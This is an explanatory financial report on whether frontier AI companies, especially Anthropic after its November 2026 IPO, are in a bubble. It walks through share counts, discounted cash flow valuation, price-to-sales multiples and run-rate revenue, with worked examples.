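# Are frontier AI firms worth their price? Discounted cash flows, market concentration and the AI-bubble thesis

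## What does it mean to say that AI firms' shares are in a bubble?

The AI-bubble thesis is the claim that investors have bid up the shares of artificial-intelligence companies far beyond what those companies will ever earn for their owners, so prices must eventually fall. It mostly concerns a small number of very large companies. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public at a valuation above $1 trillion. It had reported revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

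It is hard to say whether a company's shares are in a bubble, even when it is priced at a trillion dollars and its loss is three times its revenue. This is partly because most of the loss is an accounting entry and partly because people mean different things by "bubble".

### Shares, profit and cash

A share is part ownership of a company. It entitles the holder to a proportional part of whatever the company pays out to its owners, and usually to a vote, but some shares carry only one of these rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it offers shares to the public, describes one class of stock with no ordinary votes and a single founders' share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on money. As a public benefit corporation, the company also commits in the filing to balance its stockholders' financial interests against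 a stated public purpose. A buyer of the ordinary shares therefore gets a claim on money but very little control over how the company makes it.

Market value is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, a sum nobody has ever paid. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public, only a small part of the company usually changes hands. Anthropic (2026) reports that 1.127 billion shares, about 8% of the company, were sold at $83 each. The sale raised about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing holders who were selling. Market value applies the price at which that 8% trades to the other 92%, whose owners have mostly not sold anything. When investors later trade shares with each other, the company receives none of the money.

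Revenue is what customers pay a company, and profit is what remains after costs. Operating profit is measured before interest and taxes, and net income after them. Cash flow is the money coming in minus the money going out, and it can differ greatly from profit. For example, Amazon lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. When Anthropic's shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules make Anthropic record the increase as a loss, though no cash leaves the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an accounting loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026 and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. The loss was that large because investors had come to value the company so highly.

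### The companies

The argument involves three groups of companies. AI labs, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), train frontier models and sell access to them. Hyperscalers are the very large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle) that build data centres and rent them out, and some also train models. Chipmakers supply the hardware. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI processors, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia and many others.

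The hyperscalers and chipmakers already earn large profits. *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Nvidia had a market value above $5 trillion and a yearly net income of $120.1 billion, Alphabet $4.55 trillion and $132 billion, and Microsoft $3.7 trillion and $133.7 billion. To call these companies' shares a bubble, a sceptic has to argue that their profits will shrink or stop growing. The labs do not yet earn profits on anything like the scale their prices imply, so the bubble question is hardest to answer for them. Anthropic is the clearest case because it sells frontier models and little else, whereas SpaceX also has rockets, and Google and Meta have search and social media.

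The groups also own shares in one another. Seven suppliers and partners, including Nvidia and Google, bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock alongside the IPO. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Google's current stake in the company at 13.4% and Amazon's at 14.6%. Amazon reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, and Gerut points out that the quarter included $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income, mainly from its Anthropic stake. A higher price for an AI lab can therefore raise a hyperscaler's reported profit without any extra sales, and if the lab is overpriced, that profit is overstated.

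### What counts as a bubble

A bubble is usually defined as a price well above an asset's fundamental value, which is the present value of the cash the asset can be expected to pay its owners. Present value counts cash due later for less than cash today, an adjustment called discounting. Nobody can look up fundamental value because it depends on forecasts, and for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, two careful people can produce forecasts that are several times apart.

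Under another definition, prices are in a bubble when buyers pay them mainly because they expect to sell to somebody else at a higher price. A rough test is whether buyers would still pay today's price if they could never sell. But this motive alone is weak evidence of a bubble, since almost everyone who buys into a young company that pays no dividends plans to sell one day, and the later buyer may have sound reasons for paying more. Shares can also be overpriced without this motive, because investors who overestimate a company's future profits will overpay even if they plan to hold the shares for life.

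It makes sense to define a bubble as a period in which prices are well above fundamental value and stay there because investors expect to sell at a higher price.

Eugene Fama, the University of Chicago economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize for work on asset prices, proposed a stricter definition, in which "bubble" should mean an irrational rise in price that implies a predictable strong fall. Anyone using the word would have to predict such falls better than chance. Calling a price a bubble after it has collapsed takes no skill, because any collapsed price looks absurd afterwards.

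A large fall in a share's price, or a later recovery, is only weak evidence of whether the earlier price was reasonable. Facebook went public at $38 in May 2012 and had fallen to $17.55 by September, about 54% below the offer price (Chittum, 2026, *Wall Street calls Anthropic 'a steal' and 'generational opportunity'*). Anyone who had called the IPO a bubble looked right that autumn. By the summer of 2013 the shares were back above $38, and the company, now called Meta, went on to become one of the most valuable in the world.

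### Three claims that people run together

Much of the public argument about an AI bubble is about whether AI is useful. Whether the companies selling it will earn large profits is a separate question, and so is whether people who buy the shares at today's prices will earn a fair return. Each question needs its own evidence. Even if AI is useful and its sellers earn large profits, those buyers could earn less than a fair return.

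Customers' spending is decent evidence that AI models are useful. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times that of the same months in 2025, and businesses do not usually multiply their spending on something that doesn't help them. But useful models may not be very profitable for the labs that sell them. If customers regard several labs' models as interchangeable, competition can push prices down towards cost, and the benefit goes to the customers or to the labs' chip suppliers.

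Whether the buyer earns a fair return also depends on the price paid. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic does very well, and that one share will be worth $200 in ten years and pays nothing before then. A buyer at $83 earns about 9% a year. A buyer at $126 earns a little under 5%, which is poor compensation for the risk of owning a single young company. Better models or faster revenue growth therefore cannot settle the bubble question by themselves, because the price may already reflect them.

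The phrase "market concentration" is also ambiguous. Stock-market concentration is the share of the whole market's value that its largest companies account for, and it affects how badly a fall in a few AI-linked shares would hurt ordinary investors. Product-market concentration is the share of an industry's sales that its largest sellers make, and it affects whether those sellers can charge enough to earn large profits.

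### The prices up to early December 2026

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, became partly an AI company in February 2026, when it merged with Musk's AI lab xAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives its value as $800 billion in 2025 and $1.25 trillion after the merger. It went public in June at $1.77 trillion and raised $75 billion, before the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. Part of that price is for rockets and satellites, so it is a poor measure of what investors think of AI alone.

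OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so its valuations come from private funding rounds, in which a limited set of investors agree a price with the company. In March 2026 it reported that it was heading for a valuation of $852 billion after raising $122 billion. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for an IPO, but warned that "it may be a while". By November it planned to list in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The delay means that investors will price OpenAI against Anthropic, whose shares already trade, a point that Avery Marquez of the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital made to Gerut in August. A mistake in Anthropic's price would therefore probably carry over into OpenAI's.

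Anthropic's price has moved much more than either. Its last private round, in May 2026, valued it at $965 billion, and by August some of its backers expected an IPO at $2 trillion or higher. The company eventually proposed a range of $70 to $78 a share and priced the offering at $83 on 18 November. Trading opened the next day at $111.50. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that the shares fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, on a day when the Nasdaq index fell 2.3%. On 24 November the shares closed at $81.92, below the IPO price, and on 25 November they touched $73.85.

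Anthropic's shares then rebounded, closing at $121.04 on 3 December, higher than at any point on their first day of trading, according to *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. They closed at $126 on 4 December, 52% above the IPO price, according to 方's *Anthropic市值衝破1.6兆美元 華爾街目標價驚現59與300美元極端對立* (2026).

The shares fell by a third and rose by 70% within twelve trading days. Such swings are hard to explain by news about cash flows in the 2030s, but they do not prove there is a bubble. 快科技 attributes them partly to the small number of shares free to trade, noting that about 2.3 billion shares had changed hands since the listing, more than twice the 980 million in the original offering. When few shares are available, modest buying or selling can move the price a long way. More will become available when the first large lock-up, an agreement that stops existing holders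 from selling, expires on 15 December.

### Why reports of Anthropic's value differ

Anthropic's shares ended their first day of trading 17% above the IPO price and 13% below their opening trade, but the valuations reported in the press suggested that the company had lost more than a third of its value during the session and finished below its IPO valuation. Newspapers valued it at $1.5 trillion when the IPO was priced the afternoon before. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) put it at more than $2 trillion at the first trade, and *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion a few hours later.

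The reports used different share counts. One includes only the shares that exist today. Cape Fear Advisors, working from the final prospectus, puts this at 13.22 billion after the offering, or 13.37 billion with the 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to take. The banks used that option in full, so 13.37 billion is the right figure. The other count, called fully diluted, adds every share that the company's existing commitments could create: employees' stock options, stock units that staff have yet to earn, shares due under acquisitions, and the part of Amazon's notes that has not yet converted. Cape Fear Advisors calculates this total as 18.14 billion, which rises to about 18.28 billion with the banks' extra shares.

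| Date and price | Outstanding (13.37bn shares) | Fully diluted (18.28bn shares) | Value reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Nov, IPO price, $83 | $1.11tn | $1.52tn | $1.5tn (Oreskovic) |
| 19 Nov, first trade, $111.50 | $1.49tn | $2.04tn | more than $2tn (Constantin) |
| 19 Nov, close, $97.17 | $1.30tn | $1.78tn | $1.3tn (Bhuiyan) |
| 4 Dec, close, $126 | $1.68tn | $2.30tn | $1.68tn (方) |

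The confusion began before the listing. When Anthropic published its price range on 10 November, the valuations in headlines ranged from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traced all of them to the same filing. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (Inquisitr, 2026) is one of the few reports to mention that its figure was fully diluted.

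The fully diluted share count is better for comparing a price with future cash, because everyone it includes will share in that cash. Amazon's notes are the clearest example. They convert at about $3.37 a share, so any holder would convert them when a share is worth $126. The only reason Amazon hasn't yet received the remaining 1.55 billion or so shares is a cap on how much of Anthropic it may own. At $126 each, those shares are worth about $195 billion.

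The fully diluted count can overstate costs, because some of the stock units are pay for work that employees have yet to do, and a valuation that also deducts their full future pay counts that part twice. But leaving out nearly five billion shares is a larger error. From here on, this report therefore uses "Anthropic's market value" to mean the fully diluted figure, about $2.3 trillion at the 4 December price, and labels any figure based on outstanding shares.

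## How do future cash flows give a value to a firm that makes no profit yet?

A company that loses money now can still be worth a great deal, because its owners have a claim on everything it will pay out over its life. Nearly 40% of US public companies lost money in 2020, according to *Everything Is a DCF Model*, a Morgan Stanley paper by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan (2021). Some of them will never earn enough from customers to cover their costs. Others were spending on things that should bring in cash later, and accounting rules made them look worse than they were. A company that builds a warehouse spreads the cost over the years it uses the building, but one that spends the same sum on marketing usually has to deduct all of it from that year's profit.

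An asset has value only if its expected cash flows turn positive at some time in its life. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, calls this the "DUH" proposition in his slides *AI's Winners, Losers and Wannabes*. A discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation estimates what those later cash flows are worth today. The economist John Burr Williams worked out the method for shares in 1938, and Joel Dean of Columbia named it in 1953, according to *Competitive Advantage Period* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026).

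### Why a later dollar is worth less

If an investor can earn 10% a year on other investments of similar risk, $100 today grows to $110 in one year and $121 in two. A promise of $121 in two years is therefore worth $100 today, because the investor could turn $100 into $121 without it. The present value of any later payment is the payment divided by 1.10 once for each year of waiting. At that rate, $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 today, and $100 due in thirty years is worth less than $6.

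The yearly rate, usually written r, covers both the wait and the risk. A safe dollar is worth more than a doubtful one, so investors use a higher r for doubtful cash. The value of a firm's operations is then the sum of its expected cash flows (CF), each reduced in this way, plus a terminal value (TV) for everything after the last forecast year, n:

Value = CF₁/(1+r) + CF₂/(1+r)² + … + CFₙ/(1+r)ⁿ + TV/(1+r)ⁿ

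To get from there to the value of the shares, analysts add the cash the firm already holds and subtract its debts.

### From revenue to free cash flow

Analysts rarely guess the cash flows directly. They forecast revenue and derive the cash from it:

Free cash flow = revenue × operating margin × (1 − tax rate) − reinvestment

Reinvestment is the money a firm must put into equipment, research and working capital in order to grow. A young firm has too little history to estimate it item by item, so analysts link it to growth through the sales-to-capital ratio, which is the extra yearly revenue that each extra dollar of capital brings in:

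Reinvestment = increase in revenue ÷ sales-to-capital ratio

A hypothetical firm needs $1 of new capital for every $2 of added revenue. In its first forecast year, it breaks even while revenue rises from $30 billion to $50 billion. The extra $20 billion of revenue requires $10 billion of new capital, so free cash flow is −$10 billion. In its tenth year, revenue rises from $380 billion to $400 billion and the operating margin has reached 30%. Operating profit is $120 billion, or $90 billion after tax at 25%. Growth again requires $10 billion of new capital, which leaves $80 billion of free cash flow for the firm's shareholders and lenders.

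The ratio varies a lot between businesses. Damodaran's textbook chapter *Valuing Young or Start-Up Firms* values the carmaker Tesla as of 2011, when its latest yearly revenue was $117 million. It uses a ratio of 2.0, between the averages for car companies (1.69) and technology companies (2.20). In the slides on AI, Damodaran assumed that Nvidia's ratio would move towards 1.15. Damodaran's *Valuing and Pricing Young and Start-Up Firms* gives the Indian food-delivery company Zomato, which owns little besides software, a ratio of 5 for the first year, falling to 2.5.

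The ratio is hard to estimate for an AI lab because labs rent much of their compute. Damodaran (2026) tries to value Anthropic in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* and points out that neither the company's capital spending nor its debt shows much investment in compute, even though it has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. An analyst can treat future compute as an operating cost, which lowers the margin, or as reinvestment. Either works, but leaving compute out of both greatly overvalues the firm, and counting it in both greatly undervalues it.

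### Setting the discount rate

Most analysts build the return that shareholders require, called the cost of equity, from three numbers:

Cost of equity = risk-free rate + beta × equity risk premium

The risk-free rate is what a government bond yields. The equity risk premium is the extra yearly return that investors want for holding the stock market. Beta measures how strongly a share moves with that market. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to rise or fall by 1.5% when the market moves by 1%. Beta leaves out swings unrelated to the market, because an investor with many different shares can expect them to cancel out. For Tesla in 2011, the textbook chapter uses a risk-free rate of 3.5%, a premium of 5% and a beta of 1.5, halfway between the betas of carmakers and technology firms. The cost of equity is then 3.5% + 1.5 × 5% = 11%.

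Analysts estimate the premium because they cannot observe it. Damodaran finds the rate of return at which the cash expected from US shares adds up to their current prices, then subtracts the Treasury bond rate. His estimate for the start of 2026 was 4.23%. With a risk-free rate of 4.5% and a beta of 1.3, both chosen here for illustration, that premium gives a cost of equity of 10%.

If the whole market is overpriced, this way of estimating the premium gives too low a figure, which makes every DCF valuation that uses it too high. An analyst using this method can find that one share is expensive compared with others, but can't detect a bubble across the whole market.

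Firms also borrow, and lenders accept lower returns than shareholders because they get paid first. The discount rate for a whole firm, its cost of capital, is an average of the two returns, weighted by how much of the firm's funding comes from each group. Young firms borrow little, so their cost of capital is close to their cost of equity. Tesla's cost of capital was 10.89%.

A firm usually becomes less risky as it matures, so the chapter lowers Tesla's cost of capital from 10.89% to 6.25% by the tenth year. If the rate had stayed at 10.89% for good, with every other input unchanged, the estimated value of Tesla's operations would have been negative.

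### The years after the forecast

No one can forecast a firm year by year forever. After five or ten years analysts usually assume that free cash flow (FCF) grows at a constant rate g from then on. The sum of all those later flows then reduces to a short formula, which carries the name of the economist Myron Gordon:

Terminal value = FCF × (1 + g) / (r − g)

FCF is the free cash flow in the last forecast year. An owner who wants a 10% annual return from an asset that grows in value by 4% a year needs the other 6% in cash. If the asset produces $83.2 billion in cash the year after the forecast ends, it must be worth $83.2 billion divided by 0.06, or about $1,387 billion. That is its value at the end of the forecast, so it still needs to be discounted to today.

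According to Mauboussin and Callahan, the terminal value commonly accounts for 70% or more of a firm's value when the forecast covers ten years or less. People have complained about this since the method was introduced. In his review of Williams's book, the investor Benjamin Graham noted that the terminal value made up 95% of the total in the book's case study of an insurance company.

### An invented firm, worked through

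In the full forecast, the invented firm loses cash for three years, breaks even in the fourth and then earns more each year, up to the $80 billion derived above. After that, its cash flow grows by 4% a year. The discount rate is 10%.

| Year | Free cash flow ($bn) | Value today of $1 due then | Present value ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 0.909 | −9.1 |
| 2 | −10 | 0.826 | −8.3 |
| 3 | −5 | 0.751 | −3.8 |
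| 4 | 0 | 0.683 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.621 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.564 | 11.3 |
| 7 | 35 | 0.513 | 18.0 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.467 | 23.3 |
| 9 | 65 | 0.424 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.386 | 30.8 |
| Terminal value | 1,387 | 0.386 | 534.6 |
| **Total** | | | **630.7** |

The firm is worth about $631 billion, although it will burn $25 billion before it earns anything. The terminal value makes up 85% of that total, and the ten forecast years contribute only $96 billion. Nearly half the total, about $305 billion, comes from cash flows after year 20.

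Damodaran (2016) disagrees with investors who think a DCF must be unreliable if it depends so heavily on its terminal value, because the owner of a young company's shares does get most of the return from what the shares are worth later. He also argues that the forecast years matter, because the terminal value is a multiple of the cash flow in year 10, which depends on how revenue and margins develop before then.

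Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | Value ($bn) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 631 | |
| Losses in years 1 to 3 twice as large | 610 | −3% |
| Operating margin of 25%, not 30%, from year 10 on | 525 | −17% |
| Growth after year 10 of 2.5%, not 4% | 518 | −18% |
| Discount rate of 11% | 507 | −20% |
| Discount rate of 9% | 808 | +28% |

Doubling the early losses barely changes the result. A lab's loss this year is therefore poor evidence that its shares are overpriced, unless it also helps an investor predict the lab's margins in ten years or whether the lab will run out of money.

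Changing the discount rate by one percentage point affects the firm's value about as much as changing its distant margin by five points. Even so, Damodaran lists the belief that the discount rate is the most critical input as one of ten myths about DCFs. The table can mislead because the inputs are not equally uncertain. Two careful analysts might choose discount rates one or two points apart, but they could easily disagree by twenty-five points about an AI lab's margin in ten years. A margin of 15% would give the invented firm a value of $313 billion, while 40% would give it $843 billion.

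### Interest rates and duration

An asset's duration is the average wait for its cash, with each payment weighted by its present value. The invented firm has a duration of about 25 years. A ten-year government bond that pays 5% a year and trades at face value has a duration of about 8 years, because its owner gets some cash every year and the rest in year 10.

Assets with a longer duration react more strongly to a change in the discount rate, because the change compounds over more years. When the rate rises from 5% to 6%, that bond loses about 7% of its value. When the invented firm's rate rises from 10% to 11%, the firm loses 20%. A mature firm of the same value whose cash flows already grow at a steady 4% would lose 14%. The risk-free rate is part of every discount rate, so a rise in interest rates lowers the share prices of companies with distant profits most. These shares can fall sharply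 without any bad news about the companies.

These figures assume that nothing else changes when interest rates do. Damodaran (2016) calls that assumption a delusion common among central bankers and analysts, since risk premiums and growth usually change too. Interest rates often rise because the economy is growing faster or inflation is higher, and both can raise a firm's future cash flows. If the invented firm's discount rate and long-run growth each rose by one percentage point, its value would fall by 8%, compared with 20% if only the discount rate rose.

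### Failure and new shares

The forecast above describes a firm that survives. Many young firms don't, and analysts allow for that by weighting two outcomes:

Value = chance of survival × DCF value + chance of failure × value in a forced sale

If the invented firm has a 10% chance of failing, and selling what remains would then raise $100 billion, it is worth 0.9 × 631 + 0.1 × 100, or about $578 billion. Damodaran used the same 10% for Zomato, which was losing money but had plenty of cash after its IPO. Business survival statistics help little with very large companies. The textbook chapter cites a study of US businesses founded in 1998, of which only 31% lasted seven years, but most of those were small, and few could have raised billions from investors. For an AI lab, it is more useful to ask whether it could still pay its suppliers if investors stopped providing money for a year or two.

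A firm that burns cash often raises more by selling new shares, which leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company. The analyst doesn't need to subtract anything extra for this, because the DCF already deducts the losses that the new money covers. Without its three years of losses, the invented firm would be worth $652 billion. New shareholders put in $21 billion in today's money to cover those losses, and if they pay a fair price, they get shares worth $21 billion. That leaves $631 billion for the existing owners, which is the DCF value. Dividing this by a larger future number of shares would deduct the same cost twice.

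The argument depends on the new shares selling at a fair price. If new investors overpay, the existing owners gain at their expense, so a company with overpriced shares can raise money cheaply. Options already granted do belong in the share count, as in Anthropic's fully diluted figure. Tesla had 95.6 million shares and 13.8 million options in 2011, and the chapter's estimates of value per share ranged from $14.80 to $15.89, depending on the method used for the options.

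### Where such valuations go wrong

The terminal growth rate is the easiest input to get wrong. At 6%, the invented firm would be worth $913 billion, and at 8% about $1.76 trillion. As g approaches the discount rate, the value grows without limit. But a firm that grew faster than the economy forever would eventually be larger than the economy. If the economy grew by 4% a year and the firm by 6%, the firm's share of it would double about every 36 years. The long-run rate therefore can't exceed the economy's growth rate. *Long-run Growth Rates in Discounted Cash Flow Models* (2022) describes this limit as well recognised but not always applied in practice. If the discount rate includes inflation, as it normally does, the growth rate should include it too.

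Even the economy's growth rate may be too high an estimate for a company. Mauboussin and Callahan report research in which expected inflation best predicted how fast companies actually grew over the long run. By that standard, the 4% in the example is optimistic, and something like the 2.5% in the table would be more typical.

Forecasts of high growth before the terminal year deserve the same suspicion. Mauboussin and Callahan found that, among US companies between 1950 and 2025 whose sales had grown by at least 20% a year for three years, just over 30% kept up that pace for the next three, and 22% shrank.

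Another common error is to forecast growth and high margins without the investment needed to earn them. Damodaran calls this the free growth myth, and the invented firm comes close to it. In year 10 it reinvests $10 billion of its $90 billion after-tax profit, and its profit then grows by 4% a year. To sustain this growth, it has to earn about 36% a year on every new dollar it invests, forever. Competitors would normally want a share of such returns. If they pushed the return on new investment down to 10%, the firm's cost of capital, 4% growth would take 40% of each year's profit, and the firm would be worth $457 billion instead of $631 billion. That growth would add nothing to the firm's value, because it would earn on new money only what investors could earn elsewhere.

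Analysts sometimes count a young firm's risk of failure twice. Suppose an analyst raises the discount rate from 10% to 13% because the firm might fail, and then also applies the 10% chance of failure. The firm's value comes out at about $321 billion, compared with $578 billion when failure is counted once. The extra three points lower the value this much because they are equivalent to a chance of failure of nearly 3% in every future year, or 42% over twenty years. Damodaran advises keeping the risk of failure out of the discount rate.

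Venture capitalists, who invest in companies long before they are listed, put all the risks into one discount rate. Damodaran gives typical targets of 50% to 70% for start-ups and 25% to 35% for companies about to go public. At 25%, the invented firm would be worth only $67 billion. These rates are partly a bargaining tool and don't suit a listed company, whose shareholders can spread their money over many firms.

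### Does a DCF only dress up a guess?

Many people accept the logic of discounting cash flows but still think it is pointless for AI companies. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, Ludovic Phalippou (2026), who writes on valuation in private markets, agrees that the calculations "can be impeccable" but sees little gain in discounting cash flows from 2045 in an industry whose technological leader can change within months. He suggests that analysts who arrive at $1 trillion and those who arrive at $1.5 trillion probably differ over whether permanent growth will be 3% or 3.5%.

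That last remark is exaggerated. In the invented example, the half point would add 7%. But he is right that nobody knows the inputs, and a DCF cannot supply knowledge that the analyst lacks. An analyst can also adjust the inputs to reach any desired conclusion, as Damodaran (2026) warns students.

The best reply is that the alternatives rest on the same guesses without stating them. Williams made this argument in 1938 in a chapter for sceptics, and Mauboussin and Callahan repeat it. Phalippou himself values the company at 25 times its yearly profit to show how much profit a $1.4 trillion price requires. If a company paid out all its profit, valuing it at 25 times next year's profit would be the same as using the terminal value formula with r four percentage points above g, such as a discount rate of 10% with growth of 6% forever, or 8% with 4%. Anyone who uses the multiple has accepted some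 such pair of numbers, perhaps without noticing, whereas a discounted cash flow valuation makes them explicit, so other people can dispute them.

The finance professors Francesca Bastianello, Paul Décaire and Marius Guenzel studied more than a million analysts' reports. According to Mauboussin and Callahan's summary of the results, analysts with a good forecasting record were more accurate when they used a DCF than when they used multiples, especially for companies that are hard to value. Analysts with a poor record did worse with a DCF. Using a DCF therefore doesn't make a valuation trustworthy, and a reader has to look at the inputs.

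A valuation's inputs can be useful even when its answer is wrong, as Tesla's case shows. The textbook chapter valued the shares at $15.35 when they traded at $29, and concluded that they were significantly overvalued. It also showed what would justify the market price: revenue growth of 50% to 55% a year for ten years instead of 45%, or an operating margin of about 14% instead of 10%. Tesla's revenue grew by about 75% a year and reached $31.5 billion in 2020, more than six times the forecast, so the shares were cheap at $29. A single forecast also leaves out the small chance of such an outcome, which can justify a higher price when growth is very uncertain. But a reader in 2011 who expected Tesla to sell far more cars than the chapter assumed could see which number to change, and by how much.

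## What can price-to-earnings and price-to-sales multiples tell an investor?

Before buying a share, most investors compare the company's valuation ratios with those of other companies instead of forecasting ten years of cash flows. The price-to-earnings (P/E) ratio is a company's market value divided by one year's profit, and the price-to-sales (P/S) ratio is its market value divided by one year's revenue. Like the multiple of 25 in the previous section, both ratios depend on implicit assumptions about growth and the discount rate.

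### From cash flows to multiples

Take a company that has finished its fast growth. By the terminal value formula, its shares are worth next year's payout to shareholders divided by r − g, where r is the cost of equity. Next year's payout is this year's profit times 1 + g, times the payout ratio, the share of profit that the company doesn't need to reinvest. Dividing the value by this year's profit gives:

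P/E = payout ratio × (1 + g) / (r − g)

Profit is revenue times the net margin, so:

P/S = net margin × payout ratio × (1 + g) / (r − g)

With a net margin of 25%, a payout ratio of 70%, growth of 4% and a required return of 10%, a company's P/E is about 12 and its P/S is about 3. If the margin were 10%, the P/E would be the same but the P/S would be 1.2. Two companies with equal revenue can therefore be worth very different amounts if their margins differ.

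A company that grows by 4% a year while paying out 70% of its profit must earn about 13% on the 30% it reinvests. If that return fell to the required 10%, growth would add no value, as with the invented firm in the previous section, and the P/S would be 2.6. The shares would then be worth ten times next year's profit at any rate of growth. So for investors who require 10%, a P/E far above 10 makes sense only if they expect the company to keep earning unusually high returns on new investment. The companies in the Nasdaq-100 index typically trade at about 34 times the last twelve months' profit and 25 times the next twelve months', according to Finshots' *Is Anthropic overvalued?*

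A high P/S can be reasonable even without fast growth. According to the blog My Investing Notes, Damodaran valued Nvidia in November 2025 using a net margin of 53%, a return on equity of 64.4%, a cost of equity of 9% and growth of only 4%. These inputs give a P/S of a little over 10.

For a young company, the formula applies only to the later years, and today's multiple also reflects the growth before then. The invented firm is worth $631 billion and has revenue of $30 billion, so its fair P/S is 21. It has no P/E because it has no profit. Ten years later it is worth $1,387 billion on revenue of $400 billion, a P/S of 3.5 and a P/E of about 15. Revenue has grown thirteenfold while the firm's value has little more than doubled, yet its owners have earned the 10% a year they required. When a company's shares are fairly priced, its multiple should shrink as the growth arrives, so its share price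 should rise more slowly than its revenue.

### One price, many multiples

Anthropic lost money over the last twelve months, so a P/E on that period means nothing, and its P/S depends heavily on which revenue goes underneath. At the closing price of 4 December 2026:

| Revenue figure | Revenue | P/S, outstanding shares ($1.68tn) | P/S, fully diluted ($2.30tn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months to September 2026 | $35.3bn | 48 | 65 |
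| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $67.6bn | 25 | 34 |
| Reported forecast for 2028 | $190–200bn | 8.4–8.9 | 11.5–12.1 |

The first row makes the shares look expensive, and the third makes them look cheaper. The forecast in the third row comes from *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Wang, 2026), a Reuters report from August. Its sources said bankers and investors were applying multiples to that figure. Multiples of revenue are common for fast-growing software companies, but using a forecast two years ahead is less usual.

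The third row also makes the shares look cheaper because it divides a 2026 price by 2028 revenue. If the company pays nothing out, an investor who requires 10% a year needs its valuation to rise from $2.30 trillion to about $2.8 trillion in two years. The next buyer would then have to be willing to pay around 14 times the forecast revenue.

Revenue forecasts for a company this young also vary widely. Cape Fear Advisors measured eight growth rates from Anthropic's filing, and the slowest puts next year's revenue at about $193 billion. If the third-quarter slowdown continued, next year's revenue would be nearer $82 billion. Today's price is 12 times the first figure and 28 times the second. Anthropic reportedly expected to reach about $193 billion only in 2028, a more cautious forecast than any of the eight growth rates would give.

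Some published price-to-sales multiples confuse annualized revenue with a full year's revenue. In August, ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* (2026) calculated that a $2 trillion price was 200 times Anthropic's 2025 revenue, 30 times its 2026 revenue and 10 times its 2028 revenue. It used $10 billion for 2025, close to the annualized pace Anthropic had reached by that December, but full-year revenue was less than $5 billion, so the multiple should have been above 400. For 2026, it used an annualized pace of $65 billion reported at the end of July. Anthropic had $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months, so reaching $65 billion for the year would take almost $32 billion in the fourth quarter, nearly double its third-quarter revenue.

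The numerator varies as well. Wang's bankers used enterprise value, which is market value plus debt minus cash, since a buyer of the whole company would also get its cash. Anthropic held $114 billion in cash before its IPO, according to Damodaran, and the IPO added $91.6 billion. Subtracting both, and ignoring debt, lowers the multiple on the last twelve months' revenue from 65 to 59.

### Run-rate revenue

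Run-rate revenue, or annualized revenue, is the sales of a recent short period scaled up to a year. An investor memo published by A Letter a Day (2026) describes the AI labs' figures as extrapolations from four-week windows. Run-rate revenue is a reasonable measure for a fast-growing company, because revenue over the last twelve months includes many months when the company was much smaller. But it is a projection, and it can be much higher than the company's actual revenue over the past year. If a company's sales rise by 10% every month, its December run rate is 60% higher than its revenue for that year. If the growth continues, the run rate is about half of next year's revenue.

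A slowdown can also take a while to show up in a run rate. Anthropic's run rate was above $47 billion in May and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Third-quarter revenue of about $16.9 billion works out to $67.6 billion a year, so sales can have grown only modestly in August and September. Damodaran, who read the prospectus in October, attributes the slower quarter partly to a shortage of compute and partly to customers moving to OpenAI or to cheaper open models.

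Annual recurring revenue (ARR), a term software companies use, fits the labs badly. It was meant for subscriptions, where a customer has signed for a year and usually renews. Labs increasingly charge by the amount of computing a customer uses. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, a June 2026 interview, Damodaran explains that they do so because a lab that sells unlimited use for a fixed fee quickly loses money. Under usage-based pricing, a customer can halve its spending next month without cancelling anything. This risk matters more when a few customers are very large, and Anthropic's top five account for 25% of its revenue.

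Software companies' multiples are also a poor guide to the value of AI labs. Rolfes (2026), in *Ranking the AI Giants*, an analysis for the data firm PitchBook, notes that the usual software measures suit businesses with gross margins above 70%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for a lab is mostly compute. Anthropic's was reportedly about 40% in 2025, up from −94% in 2024. Unless that margin keeps rising, a dollar of Anthropic's sales is worth less to shareholders than a dollar of a typical software company's.

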